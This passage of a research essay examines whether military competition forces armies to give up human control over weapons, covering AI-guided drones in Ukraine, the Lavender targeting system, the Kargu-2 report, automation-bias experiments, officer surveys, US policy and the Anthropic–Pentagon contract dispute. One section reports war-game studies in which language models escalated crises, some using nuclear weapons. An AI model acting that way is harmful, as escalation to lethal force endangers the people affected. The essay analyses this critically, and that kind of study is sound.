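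An official test followed in September 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting it at least twice. This is better evidence than an interview, but three attempts are too few to measure a hit rate accurately. A drone that hits half the time would pass the test half the time, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time would still fail about one time in five. The ministry's account doesn't mention jamming.

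The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no absolute numbers, so the announcement doesn't show how many there were.

The number of drones with such guidance is just as uncertain. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. *Drone Wars*, in the British politician Tom Tugendhat's newsletter The Reset, puts the planned share for 2025 at half of all the drones Ukraine bought, though actual deliveries may have differed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that both armies had struggled to get machine learning to work in front-line drones. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing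 drones. AI guidance is clearly spreading, though it is unclear how widely, and nearly all of it is in drones whose pilots still pick the target.

### The fibre-optic alternative

Both armies also get around jamming with fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control until impact. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so a radio jammer has no effect. The pilot sees a clear picture to the end and can turn the drone away if he notices at the last moment that the target is an ambulance.

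Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. Euromaidan Press quotes Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, as saying that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI targeting. A Ukrainian drone operator told the same outlet that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that worked badly against vehicles on uneven ground. For a time, then, competition in a heavily jammed war favoured a weapon that gave its operator more control than a radio drone did.

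The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly. It has also become expensive. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool now costs around $2,500, up from around $300, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Both sides import most of their cable from China, and the price increase hurts Russia more because it relies more on cable.

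Suppose an FPV drone costs $350 and The Fourth Law's module adds $150, the lowest price the company quotes. If three-quarters of these drones hit, each hit costs about $670. At the old spool price, a fibre-optic drone would have cost $650, or about the same per hit if it never missed. At the new price, it costs $2,850. This comparison is rough, because shorter spools are cheaper and a drone able to lift 50 kilometres of cable costs more than $350. But the rise in the price of fibre might have led an army choosing between the two to stop keeping the pilot connected, even with no change in the enemy or in the quality of the AI.

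### Selection or engineering at the front

Weapons at the front change quickly, in a process that resembles natural selection. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that jamming made a drone by the Estonian company KrattWorks obsolete within three months. Its engineers redesigned the drone so that it can work out its position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. Dozens of companies try different solutions, poor ones fail within weeks, and good ones get more orders. Ukraine has built a scoring system around this competition, in which units earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange them for drones of their choice.

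Drones at the front meet the three conditions for natural selection, but this is a breeder scenario because people decide which designs to copy. Most of the improvement comes from engineers who know what went wrong. For example, the American company Skydio's X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies because the US Army had specified its requirements with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, and Russian jamming defeated it. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 trips to Ukraine in two years and built a successor that can resist jamming and fly without satellite navigation.

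"Engineering under pressure" is a better description of how these armies adapt than natural selection. Engineers borrow from other companies and from the enemy. A guidance module the size of a bar of soap fits drones from many makers, and both armies use fibre optics. Kaushal argues in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a RUSI paper of August 2026, that Russia has also built the war's lessons about reconnaissance and targeting into its institutions, and that this will strengthen its forces more than any particular weapon.

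Engineers needed to make drones resist jamming, and they did so in several ways. They changed frequencies in flight, relayed signals from drone to drone, connected drones to their operators with cables that unwound in flight, added target lock and, in a few cases, let the drone choose its own target. Only the last of these takes the choice of target away from people. The scoring system may even discourage it slightly, because a drone without a link sends back no video, so a unit that wants its points has to send a second drone to film the hit.

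### Attacks without human approval

At least two reports from Ukraine describe people killed by drones that chose their own targets. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier. His company's quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode", set to attack anything they found in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that soldiers later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

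The evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his quadcopters had no video link, so nobody saw what they attacked. The later flight showed bodies and a truck, but artillery and other drones were also killing people on that battlefield. Still, his account is specific, and he gains little by inventing a test that he says his company has not repeated. If it's true, it also shows how little outsiders know, because in March 2025, months after the reported test, CSIS concluded from dozens of interviews that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield.

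The second case has better evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others, heading for a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reports in a *New York Times* investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

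Ukrainian investigators point out that the drones sent no radio signals and carried cameras but no antennas through which an operator could reach them. The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that sells from $249. Nvidia confirmed the make from photographs. The Russians hadn't encrypted the computer's data, so specialists could examine stored terrain images and code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone should recognise and attack.

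However, everyone who examined the code was working on one side of the war. The reporters saw the debris of two other drones that had failed to explode, but *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news site Meduza, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot was steering. But they are also consistent with an older kind of weapon that flies to fixed coordinates, so the claim that the drone chose its target depends on the code.

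Russian officers chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone's software then selected what to hit there. Bondar told the *Times* that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The three people died because the drone flew into a wall before reaching the tanks. A pilot might have avoided the building or called off the attack. But requiring a Russian officer to approve each target would have done little to protect people near a petrol station that officers had already decided to hit.

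Ukraine has run similar tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until the summer of 2026, said that its forces had tried self-targeting drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said the tests had killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Either those rules have an exception for tests or the ministry didn't follow them.

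These trials support the premise that rivals will take an advantage when they see one. Each side has a reason to make its drones more autonomous, because a drone that needs no link to a pilot can't be jammed and doesn't give away the pilot's position. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to replace them with machines wherever it can.

After more than four years of war, people still choose the target in nearly all the drone strikes whose workings are publicly known. CSIS attributed the lack of full autonomy mainly to immature technology, so competition could still remove human control as the technology improves. But militaries also have a reason to keep operators that better technology may not entirely remove. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain in the short and medium term, because a drone that has flown 200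 kilometres by itself may have made an error on the way and could threaten its own side's troops.

### Lavender

In Gaza, the most serious reports of lost control involve targets that people both approved and bombed. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

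They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely he was to be a militant. Signs could include belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Commanders set the score above which someone became a target, and could lengthen the list by lowering that score. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man on the list entered his family home, and the air force often bombed him there.

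About two weeks into the war, the army approved Lavender for wide use after its staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The officers said those wrongly listed included police officers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name.

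One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and described himself as a stamp of approval. Such a check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man it had misidentified. If his account is accurate, he had control in name only.

The army seems to have had enough staff for a better check. Checking 37,000 names takes 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each, which is a month of eight-hour days for 26 officers. Analysts who can read the evidence in Arabic are scarce. But whether a man is a militant doesn't depend on where he is that evening, so somebody could have checked when his name was added to the list, before an officer learned that he was at home and might have to act quickly.

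Competition between armed forces explains little of this. Hamas had no comparable system and wasn't making decisions faster than Israeli intelligence could. The war created the demand for targets, but the pressure on officers came from their own commanders, who Abraham's sources said kept demanding more after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

Israel rejects this description. According to the Hindustan Times, the Israel Defense Forces told the *Guardian* that they do not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They also said that analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts a person approved every attack, but the accounts differ on how closely that person examined the target. Records of how long officers spent on each name could settle this, but the army hasn't published any.

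Later investigations have confirmed parts of the story. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Abraham's sources had given a limit of 15 or 20 for junior militants. This was a human decision about how much civilian harm to accept.

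The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to almost 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. An Israeli intelligence officer told the agency that a system had attached a spreadsheet headed "finals" to several people's files as incriminating evidence. The spreadsheet listed about a thousand pupils taking an exam. He noticed because he opened the spreadsheet and could read Arabic. An officer with 20 seconds would hardly have had time to open and read it. None of these reports independently establishes how common the 20-second check was.

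### The Kargu-2 report

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people concerns Libya, and it rests on a few sentences in a UN report, which may prove little. In March 2021, the UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya described fighting from the previous year, in which forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives on its target.

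The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Newspapers around the world reported that a drone might have killed people on its own for the first time.

The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in Libya. It described no particular attack of that kind and identified nobody whom a Kargu-2 had killed. Its sentence about connectivity could also describe a drone with target lock, which can keep pursuing a truck that its pilot marked before the link dropped. The word "find" suggests that the drone searched for targets itself, but the panel gave no evidence, such as software from a wreck, that any Kargu-2 had done so in Libya. The panel's job was to record breaches of the embargo, which only required showing that someone had brought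 the drone into the country.

STM, the Kargu's manufacturer, had advertised the drone's ability to attack autonomously using image recognition. After the panel's report caused alarm, STM's chief executive told the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. Both statements are weak evidence of what happened, because a company has reason to stress autonomy to buyers and human control to reporters.

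In 2021 *New Scientist* reported in a headline that drones "may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". Five years later it dropped the "may" in its headline about Kokhanovskyy's test, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (reproduced by the Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). But the evidence was a drone maker's account and an inspection of the ground afterwards.

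## Experiments, war games and surveys on delegation

In simulators, games and questionnaires, researchers decide what the machine does and what each person knows, so they can test what changes when a person is in control. They can't do this with a real event such as the attack on Zaporizhzhia, which nobody can rerun with a pilot in control. These studies are less realistic, however, because the participants aren't at risk of losing a war.

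### Machines against pilots

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had written programs to fly simulated F-16s in close combat using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew in the simulation wearing a virtual-reality headset. The program won all five fights. An equally skilled opponent would do that in about one of every 32 contests.

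The simulation gave the program the exact position and motion of Banger's aircraft, whereas a real pilot has to keep the enemy in sight or rely on imperfect sensors. The program also tended to attack head-on at very short range. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the aircraft might collide, but a simulated collision does no harm. The trials showed that software with perfect information could outfly one good pilot in one kind of fight.

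DARPA then moved the software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, though the Air Force said they never had to during the dogfights.

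DARPA didn't publish a score. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, later described the contest as roughly even against a very experienced pilot. That is far from 5–0, as one might expect once the software had to cope with a real aircraft, but it is only an official's impression. The safety pilots were there to prevent a crash. They had no targets to judge and the aircraft carried no live weapons, so the flights tested flying and not the decision to kill.

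Later trials have moved from dogfights to longer ranges. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range, again with a safety pilot aboard. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. In December 2025 Boeing's MQ-28, an uncrewed jet developed in Australia, destroyed a target drone with a live missile, and people in another aircraft kept the authority to approve the shot.

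In both cases the machine flew the aircraft and a person decided whether to fire. That fits the earlier objection that competition gives armed forces a reason to delegate only what machines do better. But if the pilot fires whenever Centaur prompts him to, his control would be only nominal. Testing the inevitability claim would require comparing an aircraft that needs approval to fire with an identical one that doesn't, and no published flight seems to have included this comparison.

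The reported gains in staff work are larger. According to an account cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. The comparison isn't a controlled trial either, because the earlier cell had much older computers and was fighting a real war. Since people still did the work, the example shows that AI can shrink a headquarters, but not that it can replace the officer who approves the strikes.

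War games can compare crewed and autonomous forces more cheaply, but their designers have to decide beforehand how well each force fights, which is the most important question. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, with rules for how well each kind fought. Such a game can help officers think about tactics, but a win for the autonomous vehicles may only reflect the numbers in the rulebook.

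### People checking a machine's advice

People in the loop have real control only if they can tell when the machine is wrong. Automation bias leads them to accept bad advice from a machine, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice because it comes from one, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded their own ship's data.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or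 still in training.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. A short introductory course could therefore leave an officer more trusting of AI than no course would, which is worrying given that the US Army cut the training of its Patriot crews. The finding about the most knowledgeable people needs some caution because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The researchers also did not assign participants' levels of experience, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways.

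Kahn and Horowitz later repeated the task with Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point, the US Army's academy, where 236 cadets took part in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

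The cadets also paid more attention to how good the adviser was supposed to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, though they say they can't prove it.

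There are other possible explanations. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. The statistical adjustment allows for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also answered in 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

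The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure may overstate their distrust of the AI. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the 524 in which they should have received AI advice on an easy aircraft (236 cadets, five rounds each, four conditions out of nine), so it seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

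Conditions in the experiment also favored human judgment more than those at many targeting desks. Participants had to identify the aircraft themselves before they received the AI's advice, while Lavender's reviewers started from a name the machine had already marked. (Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that those reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong.) And the advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. Earlier research they cite found that people make more of these mistakes with automation that is consistently accurate, which fits Hawley's warning about Patriot operators.

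Armed forces can change some of these conditions by lengthening training and by making officers record their own view before they see the machine's output. Both measures take time or money, so an army in a hurry may adopt neither.

### Crises with machines in them

Delegation might also change how a crisis unfolds. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons act so fast that a confrontation escalates before anyone decides it should.

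In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) describe a war game at RAND, an American research institute. People played the governments in a near-future crisis in East Asia, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The researchers also concluded that machines might be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, particularly signals that the opponent wants to back down.

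The players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. A government could therefore give up control in a crisis to frighten the other side, even if the machines fought no better than its officers.

Wong and colleagues rightly recommended playing more scenarios. A single game can't show whether the same players would also have escalated with crewed ships and aircraft. The rules and referees also determined what the machines did. The game therefore shows one way autonomous weapons could start a war by accident, but not how likely this is.

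Researchers have since run war games with language models as the players. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each run the governments of eight invented countries. All five escalated at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a more useful study the same year, giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to both models and about 200 national security experts. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed on many specific actions. These results are now out of date because developers have replaced every model involved several times.

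Kenneth Payne, who had expected machines to approach strategy differently from people, published a larger test in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

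These results are not a forecast of what a computer in a real headquarters would do. The models played a nuclear crisis game in which prompts cast them as leaders trying to prevail, and Payne had no human players for comparison. A different prompt or a newer model might produce a different result, and newer models have already replaced all three. The effect of the deadline is still interesting because officers are most likely to want a machine's advice when time is short, which is when at least one model gave its most aggressive answers.

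If machines make crises more dangerous, that raises *c*, which in the worked game is the harm a state does to itself by delegating. But a few simulated crises may not persuade an air force that has data on real hit rates.

### What officers want

Officers will have a large say in whether their forces delegate. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55. Each rated a series of hypothetical AI systems on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust. In what researchers call a conjoint experiment, Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the systems to estimate how much each affected the officers' trust. The features included the systems' precision, the number of civilians they killed and how far they acted without human involvement.

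On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems, still above the midpoint, and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. They also trusted manually operated systems less than shared ones, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Civilian deaths affected trust much more than autonomy did, and the highest level of casualties lowered it by about 0.31. Officers like these might accept a fully autonomous weapon if it killed fewer civilians than the alternative.

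A survey of American military cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, one of the two philosophers behind the minotaur argument, had similarly found little wish to hand decisions over completely. This is mildly surprising given the argument from speed, because cadets should understand that argument best and their lives may depend on it, yet they would rather have a machine that works with them.

Lushenko also varied which other country had adopted the system. He expected officers to trust AI more if China or Russia had it, but the country made no clear difference. Some officers said Chinese adoption made them less confident, and one pointed out that China might have developed a way to counter the technology.

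This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that a rival's choice automatically makes officers want the same weapon. Lushenko asked all the officers to imagine a large war against a peer adversary, so they may have felt the pressure of competition whichever country he named. He also did not ask them to choose between using the system and fighting without it.

He also measured trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers approve AI weapons they don't trust, and called this a serious problem. Officers' distrust is therefore a weaker barrier to delegation than it seems. A colonel who thinks her drones are unreliable may still launch them if she believes the enemy's are already on their way.

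### Whether a rival's weapons change minds

Competition can remove human control only if people who would rather keep it change their minds when a rival gives it up. Horowitz tested this in a 2016 experiment on American adults. Without context, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. Participants who read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons were significantly more likely to want the United States to develop them too. Support for using the weapons also rose when they would protect American troops.

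The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose own survey had found broad opposition to autonomous weapons, criticized Horowitz's method in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that he had given participants reasons to want the weapons but had told none of them that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians. She also pointed out that about half the participants still opposed the weapons after reading that they were necessary and effective. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he had set out to learn whether opinion could change, and that Carpenter had already measured initial opinion.

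Carpenter is right that this is a poor way to find out what people think is moral. But Horowitz's question is more useful for testing the inevitability claim, because a government that wanted autonomous weapons would surely tell voters about the enemy's. A real debate would also include accidents, which his experiment left out. He used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, so the size of the effect might be different in the country as a whole.

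The closest thing to a replication came nine years later. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. The sample of 3,128 adults was large, and the share who strongly supported the weapons roughly doubled to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). If the same people answered both questions, though, the wording of the second probably encouraged them to reconsider, and the true effect may be smaller.

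Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that a rival's weapons change American opinion. The shift in the Gallup survey was 14 percentage points, so most people's answers stayed the same, but it was enough to turn a minority into a majority. A defence minister may not need more public support than that.

It is less clear that the effect exists elsewhere. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They told some participants that the enemy was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state, but the difference had no significant effect. The experiment doesn't contradict Horowitz's, because it varied who the enemy was, not whether the enemy had autonomous weapons.

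The risk of hitting the wrong target did affect opinion in all four countries. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by three of the same researchers, had found something similar among Americans, whose support depended mainly on how prone to error the weapons were. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) likewise finds that some attitudes depend on results, especially the protection of civilians, although moral conviction is also common. Better machines could therefore persuade part of the public to accept a loss of human control even without military competition.

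The broadest recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covered six military uses of AI and included 9,000 people in nine countries, among them China, Taiwan and the United States. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, which fits the competition argument. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some of these people regard military AI as a dangerous necessity. These correlations can't show that fear of a rival caused the support.

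People can want to match a rival's weapons and still prefer that neither side had them. In the summer of 2025, a few months after the Gallup survey, CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74 per cent of Americans favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. The 1,202 respondents read arguments for and against before answering. Support had fallen from 81 per cent the year before. Many Americans apparently see the problem as a trust dilemma, and would support restraint if they were sure the rival would show it too.

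None of the participants in these studies faced defeat in a war. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey couldn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and a cadet who misjudges an aircraft on a screen faces no real consequences. The threat of defeat could push an army towards delegation, as Pearl Harbor pushed the United States into unrestricted submarine warfare. It could also make commanders stick to the weapons and people they already trust, because they have no time to test anything new. No ethical experiment can put officers in that position, and their answers in peacetime may be a poor guide to what they would do in war with a drone that needs only a change of setting to attack by itself.

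## Directives, contracts and treaty talks

The strongest version of the inevitability claim fails if states can bind themselves while facing a dangerous rival. Governments have written many rules about autonomous weapons, but a rule counts against the claim only if it forbids something the armed forces would otherwise want and the government follows it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

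### The American directive

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In 2018 the US delegation in Geneva explained that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, and that judgment does not require manual control. People can exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who finds no civilian ships in a stretch of sea can therefore send a missile to search for warships there without approving which one it attacks.

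The directive does require the armed forces to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the area and time the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. Lawyers must review the weapon, and operators need training and a clear way to switch it on and off.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages. Before development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

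Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised defences such as Phalanx when they protect a crewed ship or a base and, since 2023, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which is when competitive pressure would be greatest.

The physicist Mark Gubrud, a longtime advocate of a ban, attacked the 2012 policy's semi-autonomous exemption in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* His example is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which uses its own computers to tell enemy ships from civilian ones. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous because an operator selects the group of ships to attack. Gubrud doubted that the policy prevented anything. He probably overstates this, since tests cost money and a programme manager may avoid a design that needs two rounds of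 high-level approval. But the Pentagon has published no list of the weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether the process has ever stopped one.

A defense secretary can also rewrite the directive. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for adoption at "wartime speed". He has also announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare, which is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Neither step abolishes the review, but officers whose job is to get autonomous weapons into service quickly will have a reason to want a shorter one.

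Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to put its five-second minimum into law, which a defense secretary couldn't undo alone. The group wants this done before the weapons enter service, because after that the programmes have political supporters and units depend on them. Even its proposal would let operational commanders waive the minimum.

### What China and Russia say and do

China says it would accept a ban, though a narrow one. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. Such a weapon is lethal, runs without human intervention from start to finish, can't be switched off, kills indiscriminately and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would restrict China very little, because hardly any army would want a weapon it couldn't switch off. The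 Harpy drones China bought from Israel would probably stay legal, since they attack only radars and don't learn.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls China's position calculated ambiguity. She notes in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that China supports a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, but doesn't say when that would be. Chinese companies sell armed drones, and in 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said that some were advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Advertisements don't prove that the drones work, and Esper had reasons to stress the threat, but China has not announced any rule against exporting such weapons.

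Russia accepts that people should remain responsible for the use of weapons, but holds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of control. Gubrud recalls that around 2013 a Russian deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, urged industry to build weapons that "strike on their own" and pointed to American developments, which looks like emulation. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, Russia now uses such weapons. That would be consistent with its declared policy, which forbids very little.

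### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Contracts can also limit what an armed force does. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, sold them to the Pentagon on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy required officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts instead, and early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its exclusions.

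Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that current AI was too unreliable to run them. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Both sides have serious arguments. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters for its wars, and an officer can't plan around software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. But a company knows its product's faults, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a use in which those faults would kill people.

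The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an enemy could use to do harm. Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington, which was hearing a separate challenge to the designation, declined to suspend it. Neither of these early rulings decided the case.

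Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the agreement barred using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But department policy, under Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a human in the loop. OpenAI also added a technical limit by agreeing to run its models only on remote servers, which a drone can't reach once it has lost contact.

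Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't stop the Pentagon from buying similar models on looser terms. A contract limit binds the buyer only if every capable supplier insists on it, and each supplier that does so risks losing the business to one that doesn't. The government's response also made the consequences of refusing more severe. A supplier still has some power for a while, because replacing software takes time. According to reporting that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites, the US military used Claude in the Maven targeting system during its war with Iran, while the dispute was going on.

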